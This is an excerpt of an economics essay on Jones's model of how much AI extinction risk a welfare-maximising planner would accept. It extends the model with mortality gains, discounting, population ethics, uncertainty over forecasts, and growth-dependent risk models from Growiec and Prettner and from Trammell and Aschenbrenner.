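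Longer lives are so valuable here because the ceiling limits the utility of each year, but not the number of years. At γ = 2, a year at today's consumption has a utility of 6, and no amount of extra consumption can raise that above 7. Living one more year at today's consumption adds another 6. Jones says lower mortality and extinction risk are "in the same units", since both change how many years people live. Notes on the 2023 lecture at Markus' Academy describe the choice as "lives vs lives" instead of "lives vs consumption".

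### Halving the death rate

The model includes mortality, m, in the effective discount rate, r = ρ − b + m. If AI cuts the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, life expectancy doubles from 100 to 200 years and r falls from 2% to 1.5%.

Suppose γ is 2 and the AI adds nothing to consumption. Welfare without AI is still 325, and welfare with it is

W₁ = 7/0.015 − 1/(0.015 + 0.02) = 466.7 − 28.6 = 438.1

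The cutoff is then 1 − 325/438.1, or 25.8%. An AI that only lengthened lives would therefore justify more than three times as much risk as one that brought infinite consumption and left mortality unchanged.

| If the AI also halves the death rate | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gain in consumption | 28.4% | 25.8% | 25.4% |
| Consumption doubles once | 34.6% | 28.2% | 26.5% |
| 10% growth forever | 58.6% | 29.0% | 26.5% |
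| Immediate singularity | 100% | 30.4% | 26.9% |

The bottom two rows for γ = 2 and γ = 3 are from Jones, and the other figures are new calculations. The growth forecast hardly changes the extinction risk worth accepting when γ is 2 or 3, but it still matters a great deal with log utility.

Most of these cutoffs are close to 25% because an endless series of equally good years is worth 50 times one year at a discount rate of 2% and 66.7 times at 1.5%, and 1 − 50/66.7 is 25%. The value of a year of life doesn't affect this result, because a higher value raises the loss from extinction and the gain from longer lives in the same proportion.

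### Smaller and later gains

Jones assumes, rather than forecasts, that life expectancy doubles, and he acknowledges that this is a large change. Smaller improvements still raise the acceptable extinction risk considerably. The next table gives new calculations for γ = 2, with no gain in consumption.

| Life expectancy with AI | Risk cutoff |
|---|---|
| 105 years | 2.5% |
| 110 years | 4.7% |
| 150 years | 17% |
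| 200 years | 26% |
| No deaths except from extinction | 51% |

Ten extra years of life would justify almost as much risk as permanent 10% growth. Five extra years would justify about 30 times as much risk as the 1% rise in income that Acemoglu expects. A planner with γ = 2 would therefore learn more from a good forecast of medical progress than from one of economic growth.

These figures assume that the death rate falls as soon as the planner adopts the AI. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) doubts that AI systems just short of human-level generality would quickly reduce mortality, because new treatments need long clinical trials and then time to spread worldwide. If the death rate halved only after 20 years, the cutoff with no consumption gain would fall from 25.8% to 19.1%.

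Bostrom also considers the possibility that medicine might improve without advanced AI. Suppose the death rate would fall to 0.75% anyway and AI would lower it to 0.5%. The cutoff for an AI that also brought 10% growth would then be 18.5% instead of 29.0%, because, as with economic growth, only the improvement that wouldn't have happened otherwise counts as a benefit of AI.

### A planner who discounts less

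People who give future generations nearly as much weight as those alive today use discount rates well below 2%. If AI doesn't reduce mortality and γ is above 1, a lower rate makes the planner accept less extinction risk in exchange for a singularity. At γ = 2, the highest risk the planner would accept falls from 7.1% at a discount rate of 2% to 3.1% at 0.55%, and it approaches zero as the discount rate does.

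Even without discounting, a singularity's total benefit is worth only 50 years of today's consumption per person, because ordinary growth would eventually bring people close to the utility ceiling anyway. Extinction would eliminate the value of all later years, which grows without limit as the discount rate approaches zero.

On one view, the only good reason to discount future welfare is that humanity might not survive to enjoy it, so the discount rate should equal the annual risk of extinction. *Extinction risk and longtermism* contrasts the 0.1% annual risk used by the economist Nicholas Stern with the view of another economist, Yew-Kwang Ng, that this is at least ten times too high. With a constant population and γ = 2, a discount rate of 0.1% gives a singularity cutoff of 0.7%, and a rate of 0.01% gives 0.07%.

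Under log utility, a lower discount rate instead raises the acceptable risk, because the benefits of growth keep increasing with time. At Jones's baseline, the cutoff for 10% growth would rise from 36% to 80% as the discount rate fell to zero. Growiec and Prettner find the same pattern, with the acceptable risk rising from 13% at a discount rate of 5% to 68% at 0.2%. They state as a general result that patience raises the acceptable risk, but their figures for higher curvature don't support this. With γ = 1.5 and 30% growth, their cutoff falls from 0.28% at a discount rate of 3% to 0.08% at 0.2%.

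When γ is above 1, greater patience raises the acceptable extinction risk if AI also reduces mortality, the reverse of its effect without mortality gains. In one example, Jones lowers ρ − b to −0.45%, which makes the effective discount rate 0.55% without AI and 0.05% with it. The singularity cutoff then rises to 91.2% at γ = 2 and 91.0% at γ = 3.

The death rate falls by half a percentage point, as before, but this now removes most of the discount rate, which drops from 0.55% to 0.05%. An endless series of equally good years is worth about 182 times one year at the higher rate and 2,000 times at the lower. If ρ − b were −0.5%, the effective rate with AI would be zero, welfare would be infinite, and the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction.

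### Longer lives or more people

The 91% figure depends on Jones's assumption that the birth rate stays constant. With a lower death rate, the population then grows half a percentage point faster every year, forever. It is 12 times as large as it would otherwise have been after 500 years, and about 150 times as large after 1,000. A patient planner who adds up everyone's welfare accepts the risk mostly for the sake of these additional people.

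If the birth rate fell by as much as the death rate, r wouldn't change and the mortality gain would disappear from the calculation. At the baseline with γ = 2, the cutoff for 10% growth would go back to 4.9%. People would live twice as long, but half as many would be born, and this planner values 100 lives of 200 years and 200 lives of 100 years equally. Birth rates have fallen along with death rates in much of the world, so this case deserves as much attention as the one Jones chose.

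Jones recognizes the concern about population growth and answers it with another example. Suppose N people are born every year, each lives for L years, and every year of life has the same utility u. Without discounting, welfare in a typical year is

W = (1 − δ) × N × L × u

Doubling L doubles welfare, so the planner would accept a risk of up to 50%. Longer lives can therefore justify a large risk even if the population doesn't grow forever. But the population still doubles, and 50% is far below 91%.

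A later version of the model, summarized by Tom Houlden, separates the rate at which people discount their own lives from the rate at which society discounts future generations. Jones finds that if people discount their own lives at 1% a year, doubled lifespans and a singularity together justify an extinction risk of about 25% when γ is above 1. In his 2025 slides, he reports about the same figure for γ = 3 and notes that it holds even if the social discount rate falls to zero. The 25% figure seems a better guide than 91%, because the benefit comes from longer lifetimes rather than from population growth that compounds for centuries.

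### Counting only people alive today

Some people think that preventing future births isn't a loss to anyone. A planner who agreed would leave out births and use r = ρ + m. With ρ at 1%, this again gives rates of 2% without AI and 1.5% with it, so the cutoffs in the first table stay the same. The planner could therefore accept a 29% risk for longer lives and 10% growth without giving any weight to people who don't yet exist.

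The choice matters most for a very patient planner. The next table compares cutoffs for an immediate singularity at γ = 2.

| What the planner counts | Death rate unchanged | Death rate halved |
|---|---|---|
| Only people alive now, no discounting | 4.8% | 52% |
| Everyone, r = 0.55%, birth rate unchanged | 3.1% | 91% |
| Everyone, r = 0.55%, birth rate falls with death rate | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| Everyone, no discounting, same number of births each year | 0% | 50% |

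The second row is Jones's example. The others are new calculations, and the last extends his case of fixed births. For a planner who counts only people alive now, the acceptable extinction risk stays between 4.8% and 52%, because people's mortality limits how much future they can gain or lose. The lowest and highest results require counting people who aren't yet born.

Economists can leave out future generations and still find that extinction would be a very large loss. In his work on safety spending, Jones starts with a purely selfish calculation and shows how to add a term for the welfare of future generations, though he warns that choosing its size raises difficult philosophical questions. In the model used here, with births at 1% a year, people not yet born account for about a third of the welfare at stake if ρ is 2% and more than 90% if ρ is 0.1%.

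Bostrom counts only existing people and gets much higher cutoffs by assuming a much larger medical gain. He puts average remaining life expectancy at 40 years, and supposes that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which implies about 1,400 more years. Adopting it raises life expectancy if

(1 − δ) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any extinction risk below about 97%. If people gained only 20 years, the same calculation would give a cutoff of 33%.

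In these numbers, a year of life in the distant future counts as much as one now. Bostrom notes that discounting weakens the case for life extension. At a 3% discount rate, the two cutoffs fall to about 44% and 15%.

People may also value each extra year less as their lives get longer. Bostrom observes that few would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately, even if winning also paid $10,000. He models this by applying a curvature of 0.26 to years of life instead of consumption. At that curvature, doubling remaining lifespan justifies a 40% risk of death, and the increase from 40 to 1,400 years justifies a 93% risk.

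This weakens the argument that longer lives escape the ceiling. Jones's model assumes that, before discounting, a person's 150th year adds as much utility as their 30th. If the value of extra years fell fast enough, the total utility of a lifetime would also have a ceiling. A curvature of 0.26 is too low to produce one, but any estimate of curvature relies on evidence from lives of ordinary length.

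### One person's death and everyone's death

Jones's planner treats a 10% chance that everyone dies like the certain death of 10% of people. This equivalence is uncomfortable in Bostrom's example, where killing 96% of people for certain would let the remaining 4% live for 1,400 years. Average life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 56, yet hardly anyone would think the killing acceptable.

Growiec and Prettner (2025) show in *The Paradox of Doom* that individual death and extinction affect discounting differently, because births can follow a person's death but not extinction. If m is the yearly risk of individual death and M is the yearly risk of extinction, a selfish person discounts the future at about m + M, because either event would end their life. A family that cares equally about all its descendants, and whose births replace its deaths, discounts at only M.

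If m is 1% and M is 0.1%, the selfish person discounts at about 1.1% a year and the family at 0.1%. Growiec and Prettner also consider an evolutionary perspective, in which one birth doesn't fully make up for one death because a child carries only half of each parent's genes, so individual mortality still matters somewhat.

This limits the claim that mortality and extinction are in the same units. The claim holds for a selfish person, because death is equally final either way. For a planner who adds up everyone's welfare, it holds only if a lower death rate doesn't reduce births. A planner who cares about average welfare at each date would gain nothing from a lower death rate alone, because in Jones's model it changes how many people are alive but not how well they live.

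Growiec and Prettner assume that adopting AI doesn't affect population growth, so their own risk cutoffs leave out the gain from lower mortality. In Jones's calculation, lower mortality raises welfare through population growth. Their much lower cutoffs therefore aren't evidence against his results for longer lives.

A planner can also treat extinction as worse than the loss of the lives it cuts short. In the baseline at γ = 2, life without AI has a utility of 325 and extinction has a utility of zero, so extinction is a loss of 325. If the planner doubles that loss by giving extinction a utility of −325, the cutoff for halved mortality and 10% growth falls from 29% to 17%. If the loss is ten times the baseline, the cutoff is 3.9%. People's everyday choices about safety don't reveal the right multiple, because those choices concern individual deaths.

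### Other threats to humanity

AI could also reduce the risk of extinction from other causes, for example by designing vaccines or helping to prevent nuclear war. Growiec and Prettner accept that this would favor adopting AI and treat it as equivalent to Jones's mortality gain. But they argue that AI could also make these dangers worse, and that the risk from a misaligned AI is several orders of magnitude larger than the background risk it might remove. They estimate that humanity would survive at least a few hundred thousand years if it faced only natural hazards, and that nuclear and biological weapons might shorten that by a factor of 10 or 100.

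The reply works well against the claim that AI would save humanity from other disasters, at least at ordinary discount rates. If the background risk were 0.01% a year and AI eliminated it, this benefit would justify a one-time extinction risk of only about 0.5% at the baseline. But the reply doesn't answer Jones, whose gain comes from reducing an individual death rate of 1% a year, 100 times the background risk.

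It also works less well for a planner who discounts the future only because of extinction. Even a small yearly risk matters greatly to a planner who expects it to continue for thousands of years. Halving a permanent background risk would double humanity's expected future, so this planner would accept a one-time risk of up to about 50% to achieve it.

Background risk affects the other cutoffs too, because it adds to the discount rate. Growiec and Prettner describe the resulting paradox that people who come to believe extinction is more likely have less reason to invest in the future, including in preventing extinction. They allow an exception when people believe that a particular measure would lower the risk. Much safety spending is meant to fund such measures, so the paradox is a weaker objection to it than it first appears.

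Other extinction risks can raise or lower the AI risk worth accepting, depending on the kind of benefit AI brings. Suppose the planner learns that other dangers carry a 1% risk of extinction every year, which raises the effective discount rate without AI from 2% to 3%. At γ = 2, the cutoff for 10% growth rises from 4.9% to 5.5%, because humanity has less of a future to lose. If AI also halves mortality, the same added risk lowers the cutoff from 29.0% to 21.6%, because people are less likely to survive to enjoy the extra years.

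## Deciding without knowing which model is right, when risk may rise with benefit

All the cutoffs so far assume the planner knows what AI will do to the economy. In practice, the planner has to choose while forecasts disagree, and the risk of extinction may depend on which forecast is right.

### Averaging over the forecasts

Suppose γ is 2, the planner gives each forecast a probability, and the chance of extinction is the same whichever forecast is right. The probabilities in the table are made up, and the cutoffs in this example and its variations are new calculations from Jones's formula.

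| If the AI works | Probability | Welfare | Gain over no AI | Probability × gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-time gain of 18% | 50% | 328.8 | 3.8 | 1.9 |
| 10% growth forever | 30% | 341.7 | 16.7 | 5.0 |
| Immediate singularity | 20% | 350 | 25 | 5.0 |

Welfare without AI is 325, and the last column adds up to 11.9, so expected welfare with a successful AI is 336.9. The cutoff is 1 − 325/336.9, or 3.5%.

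This result isn't very sensitive to the probabilities. Moving ten percentage points of probability from the one-time gain to the singularity raises the cutoff only to 4.1%. An unlikely singularity adds little because utility has a ceiling. A 1% chance of infinite consumption is worth about as much to this planner as a certain one-time gain of 1%.

The result is very different under log utility. If the planner ruled out a singularity and kept the other two forecasts in the same proportions, the cutoff would be 19%. Giving the singularity a probability of one in a billion would raise the cutoff to 100%, because a billionth of an infinite benefit is still infinite. The forecast the planner considers least likely would then determine the cutoff, and better evidence about the other two would not change it.

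Doubts about γ cause the same problem. A planner who is 99% sure that γ is 2, but gives log utility (γ = 1) the other 1%, also gets an infinite expected benefit from a singularity. Even when the benefits are finite, averaging moves the cutoff toward the one for log utility. If γ is equally likely to be 1 or 2, the cutoff for 10% growth is 24%, which is above the 21% midpoint between the two separate cutoffs.

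### Small chances of enormous gains

Philosophers have studied in general terms how small probabilities can dominate a decision. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years but works only 99.9% of the time. The next ticket gives 100 years and is again 0.1% less likely to work, and so on. Each swap looks like a good deal, but after 50,000 of them the chance of any extra life is less than 1 in 10^21.

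Beckstead and Thomas show that every way of ranking such gambles has an unattractive feature. On a "reckless" theory, it is better to give up any certain benefit for a tiny chance of a large enough one. On a "timid" theory, a slightly smaller chance of a benefit is sometimes not worth accepting, however much larger the benefit becomes. The only other option is to deny that A must be better than C whenever A is better than B and B is better than C.

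Log utility is reckless about consumption, and utility with γ = 2 is timid. If an AI had already raised consumption to 100 times its old trend, then at γ = 2 making consumption infinite would justify an extra extinction risk of only 1 in 1,400. Timidity seems reasonable for consumption, but it is harder to defend for other goods, such as lives saved.

Beckstead and Thomas object that timidity makes the value of helping people depend on things nobody can affect. If the total value of the world had a ceiling, and enough good things had happened long ago in remote galaxies, ending extreme poverty would hardly matter. Timid theories can also rank strange long shots above safer options. In one example, the historians of a utopia are almost certain that its past was good too. One option would help everyone alive, but only if the historians are right. The other would help just a few people, and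 only if an unlikely conspiracy theory about a terrible past is true. A timid theory can rank the second option higher, because if the past was good, the world is already so close to the ceiling that helping everyone adds almost nothing.

Recklessness has its own problems. Beckstead and Thomas show that a reckless person can prefer a gamble to every one of its possible prizes, as in the St. Petersburg game, and so would trade whatever they won for another chance to play. A reckless person must also prefer any chance of an infinite reward, however small, to any finite reward. This is why the planner with log utility accepts near-certain extinction.

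*In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) gives the strongest defense of accepting such gambles. Its main example is a choice between spending $2,000 on malaria prevention that would certainly save a life and spending it on research with a minuscule chance of creating infinitely many blissful lives in the distant future. Most people find it absurd to choose the research, but Wilkinson argues that people's intuitions about small probabilities are unreliable. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict when fingerprint evidence had a 1-in-100 chance of being a false match as when the chance was 1 in a million.

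Wilkinson accepts that a ceiling on utility, the usual remedy among economists, avoids the fanatical choice. But with a ceiling, the ranking of two options can depend on remote events that neither would affect, such as those in ancient Egypt. This is a serious objection to a ceiling on the value of the whole world, but a much weaker one to Jones's planner, who applies the ceiling to each person's utility in each year and then adds up the results for everyone. The value of making a poor person richer therefore doesn't depend on how well the ancient Egyptians lived.

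But a planner who adds up lives can still be reckless about their number and length. In the earlier example of a very patient planner, halving the death rate could bring the effective discount rate to zero and make welfare infinite, even at γ = 2. Even a tiny chance of that outcome would also raise the cutoff to 100%. A ceiling on yearly utility prevents this only if total welfare is finite in every future the planner considers possible.

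Another reply leaves the utility function unchanged and considers what happens if the planner refuses. In *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, Hiller and Hasan (2023) discuss a puzzle in which a mugger promises an enormous reward in exchange for the victim's wallet. They propose a "many muggers" response, modeled on an old objection to Pascal's wager. Pascal argued that even a small chance of heaven justifies belief in God, and critics answered that other gods might reward different beliefs.

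A world that refused this AI might still reach a singularity later by some other route. Under log utility, refusing would also have an infinite expected value, and the cutoff formula would divide one infinity by another. The planner could instead choose whichever option gave the better chance of a singularity. If that chance were 20% with a successful AI and 5% without it, the highest acceptable extinction risk would be 1 − 5/20, or 75%. A 75% cutoff is still alarming, but the 100% cutoff also requires the planner to be certain that consumption will stay finite without the AI.

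A physical limit on consumption does more to solve the problem. Under log utility, a one-in-a-million chance of a one-time gain would justify a 22% extinction risk only if the gain multiplied consumption by a number with about 870,000 digits. No plausible physical limit is close to that high. But the planner would have to be certain that a limit exists, because any chance of infinite consumption would bring the problem back. Anyone not fully confident in current physics therefore has a reason to prefer a utility function with a ceiling, even a high one.

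### When the best futures are the most dangerous

The example also assumed every forecast carries the same risk. Jones doubts this, because an AI powerful enough to transform living standards is also the most likely to threaten human survival. An AI that raises income by 18% and then stops improving may never be able to kill everyone.

Suppose that only the singularity is dangerous. A planner who must commit before learning which forecast is right would accept an extinction risk of up to 17% in that branch. The two safe branches contribute 266.9 to expected welfare, and the singularity contributes 70 × (1 − d), where d is the risk if it happens. The total equals 325 when d is 17%. The singularity has a probability of only 20%, so the overall chance of extinction is then 3.4%, close to the original cutoff.

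A planner who could learn which forecast was right before deciding would accept a risk of only 7.1% in the singularity branch, where the safe benefits are no longer part of the decision. A planner who must commit before knowing accepts more risk because refusing would also mean giving up the 18% gain and the 10% growth.

The next table adds log utility. To keep welfare finite, it replaces the singularity with an immediate jump to 100 times the old trend, which leaves the figures for γ = 2 unchanged to the precision shown.

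| Highest acceptable risk | γ = 1 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Same risk in every branch | 24% | 3.5% |
| Risk only in the best branch, planner must commit | 95% | 17% |
| Risk only in the best branch, planner can decide later | 40% | 7.1% |

With log utility, the safe branches almost justify adoption by themselves, so a planner who commits in advance would accept a 95% chance of extinction in the singularity branch. The ability to stop is therefore extremely valuable, and it is also valuable at γ = 2. In that case, if the risk in the singularity branch were 17%, committing in advance would be no better than refusing AI, while deciding later would be worth 6.9 years of consumption per person, or about $276,000 on Jones's figure for average consumption.

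Being able to decide later can also reverse the decision. Suppose the extinction risk is 0.1% with a one-time gain, 2% with 10% growth and 20% with a singularity. At γ = 2, a planner who had to commit before knowing which benefit the AI would bring should refuse it. A planner who could wait to find out should go ahead with either of the smaller benefits but refuse the singularity.

An overall estimate of extinction risk therefore isn't enough to make the decision. If experts put the risk at 5% and all of it came from the singularity branch, the risk there would be 25%. The planner should then refuse to commit, but could safely accept the other two kinds of AI if it could distinguish them from the singularity kind in time. Growth statistics may not help much, since Jones and Tonetti's slow paths look alike for 75 years. The planner would need to test what the AI can do and have the power to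 stop it after seeing the results.

### When growth itself changes the risk

In all these examples the risk comes once, when the planner adopts the AI. It could also continue afterward and change as people get richer. Two models of this kind give opposite results on whether growth makes humanity safer.

Growiec and Prettner consider an AI that has taken over and at first serves people well, but whose side effects build up as the economy grows. Their examples include pollution, weapons that could set off a catastrophe, and people's loss of purpose in an automated world. In one version, the yearly chance of extinction is

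h = ε × log C

where C is consumption as a multiple of subsistence and ε (epsilon) measures how dangerous growth is. If consumption grows at a constant rate g, log C rises by g every year, and so h rises in a straight line. The risk never stops increasing, so extinction is certain in the end. For an economy that starts at subsistence, the expected survival time is

√(π / (2 × ε × g))

Growing four times as fast therefore halves the expected survival time. With ε at 0.0001, that time is about 560 years at 5% growth and 280 years at 20%.

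Faster growth also makes some planners willing to accept a shorter future. With log utility and a 3% discount rate, Growiec and Prettner's results imply that the planner would accept 10% growth only if humanity could expect to survive at least about 120 years, and 30% growth only if it could expect at least about 52. When γ is 1.5 or 2, their planner refuses unless ε is almost exactly zero.

That refusal depends heavily on their setting utility to zero at subsistence, which makes life extremely valuable when γ is above 1. A new calculation with Jones's baseline gives a less extreme answer. Suppose γ is 2, growth is 10%, and the yearly extinction risk starts at zero and rises with the logarithm of consumption relative to today. The planner would accept this if expected survival were at least 270 years, which means the yearly risk could reach about 0.2% after a century.

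Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, also assume that more advanced technology is more dangerous, but in their model people can pay to make it safer. The yearly risk is

h = k × A^α × x^β

where A is the most that people could consume with current technology, x is the share they actually consume, and k is a constant. They give up the rest for safety, for example by banning a dangerous process or paying for systems that detect pandemics early. In their main simulation, α is 1 and β is 2. If technology doubles and people consume everything it produces, the risk doubles. If they keep their consumption the same instead, x halves and the risk falls by half.

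A poor society has urgent uses for its income, so it spends nothing on safety and the risk rises as technology advances. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so they eventually start to pay for safety and the risk falls. Economists call this rise and fall a Kuznets curve, after a similar pattern Simon Kuznets proposed for inequality.

The simulation uses a γ of 1.5, technology that improves by 2% a year and a risk today of 0.1% a year. The risk peaks about 25 years from now, and humanity has about a 65% chance of never suffering a catastrophe of its own making. The model's formulas imply that consumption growth eventually slows to 0.8% a year, because people give up a growing share of what they could consume for safety. The risk then falls by only 0.4% a year, so it takes more than 170 years to halve.

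This outcome requires γ above 1. With log utility (γ = 1), people value further consumption so much that the yearly risk falls only in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of years. Those risks add up without limit, so a catastrophe is certain eventually. A high γ therefore makes a planner more cautious about adopting a dangerous AI and more willing to pay for safety once growth has made people rich.

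The two models differ mainly in whether anyone spends on safety. In Growiec and Prettner's model, risk grows more slowly with consumption than it would in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's if nobody paid to reduce it. But Growiec and Prettner assume that the AI's goals became fixed before anyone realized growth was dangerous, so it spends nothing on protection. If people could still correct its goals, Growiec and Prettner would expect the AI to reduce the risk in much the same way as Trammell and Aschenbrenner's planner.

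The two models also use different baselines. Growiec and Prettner's is a world with no extinction risk, so any lasting danger counts against growth. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, the danger already exists, and halting technological progress would leave it in place forever. A permanent risk of 0.1% a year gives an expected survival time of 1,000 years. Faster progress can therefore save lives by shortening the dangerous period. In their simulation, skipping ahead ten years raises the chance of long-term survival by about 0.7 percentage points.

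Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that this depends on good policy. If safety measures improve on a fixed timetable, regardless of how fast technology advances, faster progress can reduce the chance of survival to zero. Growiec and Prettner give a reason to worry about policy, which is that the decision may be made for everyone by a few political leaders and company heads who are unusually tolerant of risk and are competing with rivals.

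The benefit of speed also depends on danger coming from having a technology rather than from introducing it. In Jones's model, adopting AI carries a one-time risk. Taking such steps faster doesn't change the total risk, because humanity takes the same steps either way, but stopping before a dangerous step avoids its risk. Rushing could even raise the total risk. If doubling the pace quadrupled the yearly risk, the same steps would take half as long but carry twice the total risk. And if most of AI's danger comes when people first introduce it, the wealth it creates will arrive too late to pay for protection against that danger.
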